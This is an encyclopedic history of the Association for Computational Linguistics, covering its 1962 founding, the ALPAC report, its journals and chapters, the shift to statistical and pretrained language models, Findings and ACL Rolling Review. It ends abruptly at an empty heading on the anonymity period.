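# The Association for Computational Linguistics: Its History, Its Conferences and Their Place in Language-Model Safety Research

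## From machine translation society to the ACL, 1962–1989

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for research on computers and human language. It runs or sponsors several conferences, two journals and a free online archive, the ACL Anthology. Much of the research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appears in these venues. Some of it is about how to measure, explain or prevent harmful behaviour in the models, so the society's name appears often in the references of papers on language-model safety.

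Computational linguistics is the study of human language using computer programs and formal models. Natural language processing (NLP) is the building of programs that analyse or produce human language. Many people now use the two terms for the same field, as does Underline's *Association for Computational Linguistics*, a profile of the society on a site for recorded conference talks, but at least one of the founders insisted on a difference. Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language to another by computer. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words or word pieces, and a large language model is a very large one built as a neural network. In peer review, other researchers in a field judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

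### The founding

Machine translation researchers founded the society on 13 June 1962 and called it the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics (AMTCL), according to *Professional Society Formed* (1962), a notice in the field's journal, *Mechanical Translation*. Victor Yngve of MIT was its first president, David Hays of the RAND Corporation its vice-president and Harry Josselson its secretary-treasurer. Its stated purpose was to encourage high professional standards through meetings, publication and other exchange of information, and it welcomed members from any country. Sparck Jones (1994) estimates in *Some Notes on ACL History* that it had about 100 members in its first year or two.

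Yngve gave the best account of the story behind the notice at an anniversary panel during the society's 1982 meeting. *Our Double Anniversary* (Yngve, 1982) dates the start of the field to June 1952, ten years before the society was founded, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel brought eighteen people to MIT for a conference on mechanical translation. After an evening open to the public, they met privately for three days to debate fifteen papers. Several of the speakers taught German, Spanish or Russian and East Asian studies, and others came from the first computer laboratories. Yngve's journal, *Mechanical Translation*, followed in March 1954 and had printed 52 articles and 187 abstracts of other literature by the time the society was founded.

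The researchers wanted a society mainly because they could not control when meetings on their subject were held. Machine translation was fashionable, and other organisations kept scheduling conferences on it. In 1959 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, offered the translation researchers a place at its national conference. They declined, which Yngve thought was lucky because a subgroup of the ACM would have had weaker ties to linguistics. Four conferences followed in twenty months, in Los Angeles, Princeton, Washington and Teddington in England. The researchers founded the AMTCL nine months after the last of these, at another conference that Josselson had organised at the Princeton Inn.

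Many had hoped the society would be international, but travel costs and restrictions on leaving some countries made it mostly American. The members decided to meet alongside a computing conference one year and a linguistics conference the next. They held their first annual meeting in Denver on 25 and 26 August 1963, just before the ACM's. *Mechanical Translation* printed abstracts of the meeting's thirty-four papers, on subjects from syntactic analysis to research procedures.

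### The ALPAC report

Nearly all of this work depended on the US government. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the National Science Foundation, the CIA and the Pentagon, which had funded machine translation for about a decade. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Its members included two prominent figures in the AMTCL, Hays, the society's president in 1964, and Anthony Oettinger, its vice-president when the report came out in 1966. Both had worked on machine translation and had lost faith in its progress, according to *ALPAC*, a historian's rereading of the report thirty years later (Hutchins, 1996).

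ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to useful text in another language, without human translation or editing. By this definition, the committee found, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and nobody would soon. After eight years of work, the project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output. The committee also cited a test in which readers of raw machine output in physics worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations, with comprehension 29 percent lower. Human correction reduced the gaps to 11 and 13 percent, but the Air Force's corrected machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside human translators charged about $33.

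The committee doubted that there was a problem to solve. The government's main translation service had some 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC therefore recommended funding practical improvements to translation, including machine aids for human translators, and computational linguistics, which the agencies should support "as science" whether or not it helped translation. A covering letter records a fear that readers would take the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too. To prevent this, Pierce added a statement requesting $2.5 to $3 million a year for the subject, at four or five centres.

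The report's critics had some good points. Hutchins objected that the committee had compared the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration built to handle only a small prepared set. He also estimated that American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million than to the committee's much-quoted $20 million, and he faulted the committee for considering only the government's need for translations from Russian. He agreed with the committee that the output was poor. The head of the Georgetown project, whom Nelson (1967) interviewed for the journal *Science*, predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years.

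The report seems to have entrenched a decline in funding that had already begun. Nelson wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years before it, and by Hutchins's account the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962. Hutchins judged that the report ended substantial American support for machine translation for some twenty years. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* says the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985, when it sponsored a conference jointly with the ACL. Some projects did continue after 1966. Josselson kept his at Wayne State University going until 1972, and Winfred Lehmann, another early president of the society, kept his at Texas going until 1975.

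### The change of name

On 24 July 1968, at its annual meeting in Urbana, Illinois, the society dropped machine translation from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. The change came less than two years after the report, but the evidence that the society was retreating from a discredited subject is weaker than the timing suggests.

Most of the evidence on why the society changed its name in 1968 comes from Donald Walker, who was president that year. His *A Society in Transition* (Walker, 1982) records that the eventual name was already a candidate in 1962. Members voted for it at an "unofficial meeting" in 1963, but the vote did not stand because nobody had amended the constitution. ALPAC did not yet exist, so its report cannot have been the source of the idea. Walker gave as the main motive in 1968 a belief, "shared but by no means universal", that the field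 had to deal with more basic questions first, and he called the ALPAC report a focal point of the quarrel between research and application. He also mentioned a growing interest in other uses, such as information retrieval and the analysis of literary style. He never wrote that the report or the loss of money caused the change. The report probably strengthened a faction that had existed since the founding, though this rests on one officer's memory fourteen years later.

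The same group had hoped that the report would bring money for basic research. In 1966 the society's newsletter, *The Finite String*, greeted the report with a headline about the bright potential of language analysis by computer. Walker recalled that in the years just after, the case for funding the subject as a science seemed to frighten the agencies.

Hays gave the new name his own meaning. In *2002* (Hays, 1982), he wrote that when the society began, researchers had programs that could parse sentences, or work out their grammatical structure, and had just run into the problem of meaning. He thought computational linguistics had since contributed a distinct idea, that one can design computation on the pattern of linguistic theory. He placed natural language processing within artificial intelligence, which he saw as continuing an older habit of translating every problem into one universal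 formal scheme. The distinction was already weakening in practice. When the society planned a conference on applications for 1983, the organisers considered putting "computational linguistics" in the title but chose "natural language processing" because they expected the older term to keep people away.

By 1982 the society had recovered. In *On the Present*, Sondheimer (1982) counted more than 1,200 members and recalled some difficult times since the founding. Chapin (1982) noted that most of the topics at the 1977 meeting would have fitted the 1982 programme just as well, which he attributed to persevering people and very hard problems, not stagnation.

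### The journal

The society had more trouble with its journal than with its meetings. In 1965 the AMTCL adopted *Mechanical Translation* and added "and Computational Linguistics" to the title. *Reflections on 20 Years of the ACL* (Walker, 1982) reports that the journal could not attract enough manuscripts and that its last issue, dated 1968, came out in 1970. For the next few years the society had only its newsletter.

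Hays launched a successor, the *American Journal of Computational Linguistics*, in 1974. He had planned to print extended abstracts and put the details, programs and computer listings on microfiche, sheets of film that hold miniature pages. But the National Science Foundation approved a grant on condition that the society publish on microfiche alone. Microfiche-only publication relied on cheap, convenient reading machines becoming available, and they never did. According to Walker, authors were reluctant to publish in a medium that only a dedicated few would read. The journal stayed on microfiche until 1978, and George Heidorn brought out the first printed issue in 1980.

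According to The Finite String's *Minutes of the 1982 ACL Meeting* (1982), Graeme Hirst suggested at the business meeting that the word "American" no longer suited the journal. In 1984 the journal dropped the word and took its current title, *Computational Linguistics*. MIT Press has published it since 1988.

### How conference papers became final publications

Around 1980, computational linguists began to treat conference papers as the lasting record of their research. In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences and publish the lasting record later, in a journal.

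The early meetings were modest, with panels and a handbook of abstracts. Proper proceedings with full papers date from 1979 at the latest, according to Sparck Jones, and rigorous refereeing became established over the 1980s. The programme committee for the 1982 meeting in Toronto, which drew 138 registrants, accepted 16 of 43 submissions (37 percent), about the same rate as in 1981.

Getting a paper into the annual meeting then became harder. Nerbonne (2002), in *Forty Years of ACL Meetings, 1963-2002*, written when he was the society's president, gives a typical acceptance rate of around 25 percent for the years with statistics, which are most of those since 1983. The calls for papers asked for substantial, original and unpublished research that emphasized completed work over intended work. Because accepted papers had already met a standard stricter than that of many journals, researchers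 in the field regarded the proceedings as "archival" and saw no need to publish the papers again. The journal could not have held all this work anyway, since it published fewer and longer papers. In June 1982 its editors had nine papers in production and sixteen under review, and a single meeting had accepted as many papers as were under review.

Nerbonne called the policy controversial and thought it had drawbacks. Many members could get their travel paid only if they had a paper on the programme, so rejecting three papers in four also kept some of them from attending. A lesser drawback affected careers, because university committees outside the field often did not know how selective the conference was, and some gave conference papers no credit as scientific work. The proceedings also had high status, but few people outside the membership could easily get them.

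The remedy that Nerbonne described came only in the late 1990s, when the society began attaching specialised workshops to the main conference and publishing the workshop papers separately. This let more people attend and present a paper, while the main programme stayed as selective as before and its proceedings kept their prestige.

### The European chapter

Distance also kept people away. In 1981, only 218 of the society's 1,208 individual members lived outside the United States, and few of the Europeans could get to the annual meeting. Harry Somers argued for a European branch at the 1982 business meeting, partly for these reasons and partly because Europeans needed a simpler way to pay their dues and receive their mail.

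The members amended the constitution on 17 June 1982 to allow regional chapters, and the executive committee chartered the first, the European Chapter (EACL), the next day. Under the constitution printed in The Finite String's *European Chapter Formed* (1982), any ACL member living in Europe belonged to the chapter automatically. The chapter elected its own officers for two-year terms and chose the time and place of its meetings, but the ACL could review any of its decisions.

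The chapter held its first conference at the University of Pisa on 1 and 2 September 1983, and others followed every two years. The organisers had said in the call for papers that there would be no full proceedings, only abstracts in the society's journal and perhaps a few papers recommended for publication in full. They evidently changed their minds, because there is a proceedings volume, ACL's *First Conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (1983).

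## Statistical methods, new conferences and a free archive, 1990–2017

### From written rules to counted words

Most programs that researchers described at the society's early meetings followed rules. A linguist wrote a grammar and a dictionary, and the program applied them to each sentence. In the 1990s much of the field turned to programs that learn from large collections of text (corpora) by counting which words occur together.

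Church, in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?* (1999), described the turn to statistical methods as a revival of the 1950s, when linguists commonly classified words by the words they appeared with as well as by their meanings. Interest then faded, in his view partly because of Noam Chomsky's criticism of word-sequence statistics in 1957 and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's criticism of neural networks in 1969. He thought the most immediate reason for the revival was that much more text had become available. Ten years earlier, researchers had considered the one-million-word Brown Corpus large, but by 1999 they routinely ran experiments on many gigabytes of text.

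The simplest useful model of this kind is the bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Suppose that "the" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "the cat" occurs 20 times. The estimated probability of "cat" after "the" is then

P(cat | the) = 20 / 1,000 = 0.02

The program multiplies these estimates, one for each word, to get the probability of a whole sentence. A trigram model uses the previous two words, and an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1. McMahon and Smith (1996) called such a model linguistically naive, but noted that it is easy to build and that the well-developed mathematical theory of Markov models applies to it.

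Pairs that never occur in the text cause a problem. If "the walrus" is missing, its estimated probability is zero, and because the program multiplies the probabilities of the pairs, every sentence containing "the walrus" also gets zero, even if the sentence is ordinary English. Collecting more text helps, but there are so many possible pairs that most will always be missing.

### Language models before 2018

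Brown, deSouza and colleagues at IBM measured the extent of this problem in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, which the society's journal published in December 1992. They counted word sequences in about 366 million words of English. Their vocabulary of some 260,000 words allowed 68 billion different pairs, but only 14.5 million occurred, more than half of them just once. The group calculated that in a fresh sample of English, simple counting would give a probability of zero to 2.2 percent of the word pairs and 14.7 percent of the three-word sequences.

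IBM wanted language models as parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser has to identify a speaker's words from a noisy signal, and several strings of words may fit the sound. The system therefore combines the probability that a given string would produce that sound with the probability that the string would occur in English. The language model supplies the second probability. The same reasoning works for translation, where the "signal" is a sentence in another language, and for spelling correction.

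One remedy for missing sequences was to mix models, relying more on counts of pairs and single words where the three-word counts were low. Brown and colleagues also sorted words into classes, so that data on "Thursday" could improve predictions about "Friday". Their procedure started with each word in its own class and repeatedly merged the two classes whose merger lost the least information about which class follows which. For the full vocabulary they used a version that needed less computation and began with the most frequent words, and they ended with 1,000 classes. The program was given no information about meaning or grammar, yet one class held the days of the week and another held "that" with two of its common misspellings.

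With classes, the share of three-word sequences that would get a probability of zero fell from 14.7 to 3.8 percent. The predictions hardly improved. The group measured them by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the Brown Corpus, the word model scored 244, the class model 271 and the two combined 236. However, the class model needed only about a third of the storage. Brown and colleagues said they had not yet shown the full value of the method.

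Fifteen years later, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google trained n-gram models on up to two trillion words and other tokens, spreading the work over many computers. Their paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, appeared at that year's EMNLP conference in Prague. The largest models held about 300 billion word sequences. At that size, the standard ways of dealing with unseen sequences took a lot of computation, so the group used a crude method it named "Stupid Backoff". If a sequence was missing, the program looked up a shorter one and multiplied its score by a fixed penalty. The resulting scores were not true probabilities, but as the training text grew, translations made with Stupid Backoff came close in quality to those made with the best standard method. The paper's title used the phrase "large language models" at one of the society's conferences more than a decade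 before chatbots made it familiar, though these models stored counts and could not hold a conversation.

By 2016 translation researchers were moving to neural networks, which learn numerical weights instead of storing counts. The networks could handle only a fixed list of words, typically 30,000 to 50,000, so they had trouble with names, compounds and other rare words. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch addressed this in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, presented at the 2016 ACL meeting in Berlin, by adapting a data compression method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one symbol. Common words end up whole, while a rarer word such as "lower" may be split into "low" and "er". Compared with a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary, the method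 improved translation by up to 1.1 points from English to German and 1.3 from English to Russian on BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100. Many later large language models split text in this way or a similar one.

These papers were about improving speech recognition and translation, and none was safety research. But they show that language models were an established subject in the society's journal and conferences well before 2018.

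### Special interest groups and the origin of EMNLP

The conference in Prague where the Google group presented its work belonged to a special interest group (SIG), whose members share a subject and organise their own events. ACL SIGWAC, for instance, is for people who use the web as a corpus. Anyone can join by signing up to a mailing list. It has its own constitution and aims to hold workshops and shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same problem and data.

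SIGDAT, the group for linguistic data and corpus-based methods, grew out of the Workshop on Very Large Corpora, first held just before the 1993 ACL meeting in Columbus, Ohio. Church recalled that more people came than anyone could have predicted. The organisers held a second workshop in Kyoto the next year. According to *Natural Language Processing Using Very Large Corpora*, a book based on the workshops, they then registered SIGDAT with the ACL to manage what had become an annual event.

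SIGDAT also runs the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), which first met in Philadelphia in 1996. The fourth workshop, which Dagan (1995) had announced for 4 August in *Fourth Workshop on Very Large Corpora (WVLC-4)*, was due to meet in Copenhagen that same year. The archive's page for *Other Workshops and Events (1996)* lists a separate volume of 15 papers for each. The usual account, given in SIGDAT's *Past EMNLP Conferences*, that the workshop "turned into EMNLP in 1996" is therefore a little too simple. The workshop kept its own name until 1998. In 1999 and 2000, SIGDAT held a single joint conference under both names, as the archive's page for the *Workshop on Very Large Corpora (VLC)* shows, and after that only the name EMNLP remained.

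A SIG can make many of its own decisions. Before EMNLP 2008, SIGDAT surveyed attendees of the 2007 ACL meeting, and its wider membership by email, about when and where to hold the conference. SIGDAT's *2008Q3 Reports* (2008), a report to the ACL, says respondents strongly preferred the autumn, and the group chose late October in Honolulu. EMNLP gave researchers another selective conference each year besides the annual meeting, and it grew. EMNLP's main volume for 2017 had 324 papers, according to the archive's list for the *Special Interest Group on Linguistic data and corpus-based approaches to NLP (SIGDAT)*.

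### Madrid and the North American chapter

The annual meeting was always held in North America for its first 34 years, until the society met in Madrid in 1997. Nerbonne wrote in 2002 that the ACL had since worked hard to involve computational linguists from around the world, and that interest and attendance had risen as a result. The meeting now usually rotates among Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region.

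Europeans had had a chapter since 1982, but the Americans and Canadians had only the ACL itself, which was supposed to be international. A North American chapter, NAACL, was formed in 1998 to correct this. Its first conference opened in Seattle on 29 April 2000, jointly with the society's conference on applied language processing. Accounts of the chapter's origin give different dates because some refer to its formation and others to its first conference. Sparck Jones puts both in 2000. She also says the chapter mattered to the society as a whole because, with chapters on both sides of the Atlantic, the ACL became a top-level organisation above them. An Asia-Pacific chapter came later.

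NAACL normally skips its own conference in years when the ACL meeting is in North America. It also serves Central and South America, and in 2025 it changed its name to the Nations of the Americas Chapter, keeping the same initials.

### Who answers to whom

The ACL's executive committee is responsible for the society and its annual meeting. Each year the society elects a new vice-president, who becomes president a year later. Each chapter has its own officers and runs its own conference, but answers to the ACL. SIGs register with the ACL and report to it.

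The people who run a conference usually serve for that one event. For EMNLP in 2008, Mirella Lapata and Hwee Tou Ng ran the programme, Sebastian Padó the publications and Priscilla Rasmussen the local arrangements. Such chairs answer to the body that owns the conference, which is the executive committee for the annual meeting, a chapter's officers for a chapter conference, and SIGDAT for EMNLP. A conference's rules may therefore come from the society, from the chapter or SIG, or from that year's chairs, and the next year's chairs may drop any rule that only the previous chairs had set.

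### The ACL Anthology

By 2000 the society had almost four decades of papers that were still hard for non-members to get, and Steven Bird set out to put them online in what became the ACL Anthology. According to SemDial, a workshop series whose archive reuses the Anthology's software, Bird directed the Anthology from 2001 to 2007, followed by Min-Yen Kan until 2018 and then Matt Post.

The Anthology included the society's journal and the proceedings of its annual meetings, chapters and applied conference. It also held work from outside the society, such as the proceedings of COLING, a separate international conference on computational linguistics, and of the Message Understanding Conferences, which tested programs that extract facts from text. An early front page, quoted by the Chinese blog 52nlp, gives the total as more than 14,100 papers. New proceedings appeared at about the time of the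 conference, but journal articles did not appear until a year after publication. Nerbonne was pleased that the society's history would "no longer languish on older members' shelves" and that its less formal publications would be as easy to find as the main proceedings.

As of December 2026, the Anthology holds 139,573 papers from 548 venues (conferences, workshops and journals). *Two Decades of the ACL Anthology* (Bollmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports about 88,000 at the end of 2023, so more than a third of the papers were added in the last three years. Volunteers have done nearly all the work, but since 2021 the ACL has also paid assistants to help add new volumes, at about 20 hours a month.

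Anyone can read the Anthology's papers without paying or registering. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, users may copy and adapt ACL papers from before 2016 for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share any adaptation on the same terms. The licence for papers from 2016 onward requires only credit, so it also allows commercial use. Neither licence covers material that the Anthology hosts for other organisations. Bollmann and colleagues warn that even for ACL papers the copyright information is imperfect, because volunteers without legal training have managed it.

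Every paper has an identifier, and since 2020 its parts have been easy to read. An example is 2026.eacl-long.241:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2026 | year |
| eacl | venue, here the European chapter's conference |
| long | volume, here the long papers |
| 241 | number of the paper in that volume |

The paper in question, *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), tests whether language models can tell real Persian proverbs from invented ones. Paper number 0 is for a volume's front matter, as *Anthology Identifiers* explains. Older identifiers are more cryptic. The IBM paper on word classes is J92-4003, where J stands for the journal, 92 for the year, 4 for the issue and 003 for the paper. In D07-1090, the Google paper, D stands for EMNLP. All workshops once shared the letter W, and the Anthology's volunteers have still not matched every old workshop paper to its series.

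The archive also lets researchers study the field in bulk. Bird, Dale and colleagues argued in *The ACL Anthology reference corpus* (2008) that the Anthology could be studied as well as consulted, and released a standardised version of about 11,000 papers for that purpose. Researchers have since used the Anthology to study the balance of men and women among authors, the influence of industry and the habit of ignoring older papers. In 2012, Ashton Anderson, Dan Jurafsky and Daniel McFarland used it to trace the society's research topics from 1980 to 2008. They found that between 1989 and 1994, when the US government sponsored much of the research, authors became more likely to keep publishing.

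More recent studies have been larger. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *NLP for Social Good*, counted Anthology papers in nine areas of social benefit, such as healthcare and education, and found that some areas had grown much faster than others. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked more than 17,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops for references to works that do not exist, an error that language models often make. It found at least one such reference in about 300 papers. This search would be much harder if the papers were behind several publishers' paywalls.

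Gaps in the Anthology limit its use for measuring a subject such as safety research. It has no citation data, so researchers have to extract citations from the papers or get them elsewhere. Many early volumes are missing. Most papers from before about 2016 have no abstract in its records, so a search of abstracts will undercount older work.

### A journal with conference-length papers

For most of this period, authors had two main places to publish. Conferences decided quickly on short papers, usually accepting or rejecting them outright. The society's journal allowed revisions but was meant for longer articles. In 2013 the society added a third option, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL).

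TACL takes papers of about conference length but reviews them as a journal does. Its reviewers can ask authors to revise and resubmit a paper, which conference reviewers typically cannot do. Authors can submit in any month, and accepted papers go online as soon as they are ready. Authors may then present the paper at one of the ACL's conferences in the same year or the next, so they still reach a conference audience. They also get a journal publication, which probably helps those whose universities give little credit for conference papers.

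## Pretrained language models, Findings and shared review, 2018–2022

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained a separate program for each language task, such as answering questions or finding names, using examples that people had labelled for that task. Labelled examples cost much more than ordinary text. In pretraining, researchers train a language model on a large amount of ordinary text and then reuse it for many tasks. Two papers at successive NAACL conferences did much to make this standard practice.

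Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced a system named ELMo. They trained two language models together on about 30 million sentences, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. Most earlier methods stored a single list of numbers for each word, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. ELMo computed the numbers from the whole sentence. It produced three layers of them for each word, and the program for each task learned how to mix the layers:

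ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the layers, the s values are weights that add up to one, and γ scales the result. The group then froze the language model and fed its output into an existing program as extra input. On SQuAD, a test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised one program's score from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) kept the pretraining in *BERT* but stopped freezing the model. They used 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and trained the model to predict a word from the words on both sides of it. Since the full sentence would include the answer, they picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random and replaced most of them with a blank marker for BERT to fill in. The marker would never occur in the later tasks, so they replaced a tenth of the chosen pieces with random ones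 instead and left another tenth unchanged. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researcher adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, adjusting every weight in the model. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud processor. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model. Later models have long since passed both this score and ELMo's.

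Devlin and colleagues' paper on BERT won best long paper at NAACL in 2019. In it, they listed the IBM word classes of 1992 among the early attempts to learn widely useful representations of words. In *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026) extracted the names of methods, datasets, metrics and tools from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers published between 2000 and 2022. They found that pretrained models such as BERT had become mainstream by 2022.

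### The GPT models

The models that led most directly to today's chatbots appeared outside the ACL's venues. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its website in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with a technical paper attached. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it released only a much smaller version. In May it released a somewhat larger one and began sharing the biggest models with selected partners. No ACL reviewer or committee took part in this early and widely discussed safety decision about a language model.

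GPT-3 followed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference outside the ACL. The model had 175 billion weights, and users did not need to fine-tune it. They described the task in words, with or without a few examples, and the model continued the text. The ACL venues were a main outlet for language-model research in these years, but anyone who read only their proceedings would have missed both models.

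### More papers, and more company authors

Submissions to the ACL meeting rose from 1,419 in 2017 to 1,621 in 2018, according to Synced's *AI Asia Conference* (2018). By 2020 they had more than doubled to 3,429, of which the chairs accepted 778 (Chai, Schluter and Tetreault, *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*, 2020).

The longest series of paper counts comes from Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They collected 58,687 papers from the Anthology and sorted them by venue and year:

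| Year | ACL meeting | EMNLP | All venues studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 363 | 256 | 2,312 |
| 2017 | 342 | 340 | 2,542 |
| 2018 | 421 | 553 | 2,896 |
| 2019 | 726 | 1,033 | 4,043 |
| 2020 | 1,073 | 1,601 | 4,099 |
| 2021 | 1,461 | 1,617 | 5,133 |
| 2022 | 1,473 | 1,813 | 5,272 |
| 2023 | 2,494 | 2,468 | 6,778 |
| 2024 | 2,284 | 2,580 | 7,822 |

The counts exaggerate the growth of the main programmes. The 2020 figure for EMNLP is more than twice the number of papers in the main programme, so it must include papers from other volumes, whereas the 2017 figure was close to the number in the main volume. Still, submission numbers alone show that the field grew very quickly after 2018.

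Bosten and Kleinberg also counted the papers with at least one author at a for-profit company. Their share was below 25 percent from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36 percent in 2022. Over the whole period it was 35 percent at EMNLP and 32 percent at the ACL meeting, but only 18 percent at workshops. Most of these papers were collaborations, since fewer than 3 percent of all papers came from companies alone. Bosten and Kleinberg call such an affiliation a conflict of interest by definition, but they did not test whether it changed anyone's results. They recommended that authors declare these interests when submitting a paper, which the ACL did not require. A declaration would be especially useful in safety research, where an author may work for the company that built the model under study.

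### A chapter for Asia and the Pacific

More of the submissions and members were coming from the Asia-Pacific region, which had no chapter. The society launched one, AACL, on 18 July 2018, according to AACL's *News*. Its founding chair was Haifeng Wang, who led the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. Synced reported that the chapter would meet in 2020 and every two years after that.

The first AACL conference took place online from 4 to 7 December 2020, jointly with an existing international conference on natural language processing. Travel costs had limited participation in the society's meetings since the 1960s, and the organisers noted in their call for papers (ACL, 2020) that nobody would need to attend in person.

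### Findings

Conferences had limited places for talks and posters, so as submissions grew, programme chairs had to reject more papers that reviewers thought sound. Authors then sent them to the next conference, where new reviewers had to review them from scratch.

In 2020, EMNLP's chairs created Findings, an online publication for papers that did not get into the main conference but that the chairs considered "solid work with sufficient substance, quality and novelty" (quoted in Paper Digest's *EMNLP 2020 (Findings Track) Highlights*, 2020). The main conference accepted 752 of that year's 3,359 submissions, according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021). The Anthology's page for *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* lists 448 items in the first volume, probably including the front matter. Findings therefore raised the share of submissions that EMNLP published from about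 22 to about 36 percent.

Some researchers had doubts about the plan. *EMNLP Findings* (2020), an open letter to the chairs, reported that students working on niche topics feared reviewers would send their papers to Findings when the main conference would previously have accepted them. Universities have also differed in how much credit they give for a Findings paper. But the format lasted, and the ACL meeting adopted it in 2021.

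### One paper's route through ACL Rolling Review

Findings did not solve the problem of repeated reviewing. Members broadly agreed by 2019 that the reviewing system was not working, and the society set up a reviewing committee at that year's meeting in Florence. Hinrich Schütze, then the ACL's president, put the committee's long-term proposal to the members. The proposal would separate reviewing from acceptance, so that one set of reviews could serve several conferences. The resulting service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), started as an experiment in May 2021.

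Under the current rules of ACL Rolling Review, a long paper has up to eight pages and a short one up to four, not counting references. Authors remove their names, add a section on limitations and complete a checklist on responsible research. They choose a topic area and submit the paper by the deadline of one of the year's review cycles. If the limitations section is missing, the editors will reject the paper without a full review, which is known as desk rejection.

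An area chair, a researcher who handles a handful of papers, then checks whether the automatically chosen reviewers are suitable. At least three reviewers write reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*. The reviewers and the students do not know each other's identities. The students answer the criticisms, and the reviewers may discuss the paper and change their reviews. The area chair then writes a meta-review, which sums up the reviews, lists important revisions and advises whether a conference could accept the paper as it is. Anyone involved can flag the paper for a separate ethics review.

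ARR does not accept or reject the paper, so if the reviews are weak, the students can revise it and submit it in a later cycle with a link to the old version and a reply to each criticism. It goes back to the same reviewers where possible. New reviewers see the earlier reviews only after writing their own, so that they judge the paper independently.

If the reviews are good, the students can commit the paper, which means sending it with its reviews to a conference. The conference's programme chairs then accept it for the main programme or Findings, or reject it. The students cannot start another ARR cycle while they wait, but if the paper is rejected, they may revise it and try again.

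### Complaints about ARR

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) faced its first large test with the 2022 ACL and NAACL conferences, when it handled about 3,000 submissions in a single month. *The Future of Reviewing in the ACL Community*, which Schütze compiled that year from the views of conference chairs, ARR staff and members, records complaints about the process.

Conference chairs found the reviews hard to use because reviewers had not written them for a particular conference. ARR had also dropped tracks, the subject divisions in which earlier conferences had compared similar papers. In one track at the 2022 ACL meeting, the chairs had to compare meta-reviews by 64 different editors. People in small subfields such as morphology, the study of word forms, feared that outside reviewers would judge their papers badly, or that nearly all their papers would fail in an unlucky round. Only about three-quarters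 of reviews arrived within the original one-month cycle, so ARR had to assign four reviewers to each paper. Authors also complained that the same harsh reviewer might now review a paper again after it was rejected, whereas under the old system it got new reviewers at the next conference.

ARR has since changed on most of these points. Authors now choose a topic area, and senior area chairs supervise each one. Reviewers judge every paper by a common standard, as if it had been submitted to the ACL meeting. Authors can ask for new reviewers but must now give a reason. The cycle grew to six weeks and then to two months, and the usual number of reviewers fell to three.

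The separation of reviews from decisions remained unpopular with some authors, who would get a high score from ARR and then be rejected by the conference. In 2024 the society asked a new committee to look into it. Schwartz, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *ACL Standing Committee on Peer Review (COPR) Report 1*, surveyed the community and found that 60 percent of authors wanted to keep the separation and 33 percent wanted to end it. Authors seem to have valued the freedom to choose a conference after seeing their reviews more than they disliked unexpected rejections.

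The committee therefore kept the system and proposed five ten-week cycles a year instead of six two-month ones. In its sample schedule, reviewers had almost three weeks to read, authors had a week to reply and area chairs had about two weeks for meta-reviews. ARR's January, March and May 2026 cycles fit this plan.

The committee was also interested in letting ARR decide which papers get into Findings. Authors favoured this by 55 to 33 percent, but the area chairs who would recommend papers are sometimes still doctoral students. If they were too generous, the overall acceptance rate of 35 to 40 percent could rise, and some respondents feared that their employers would then think less of their publications. Longer cycles could not stop the number of submissions from growing, and ARR began to cap submissions in October 2026.

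### The anonymity period

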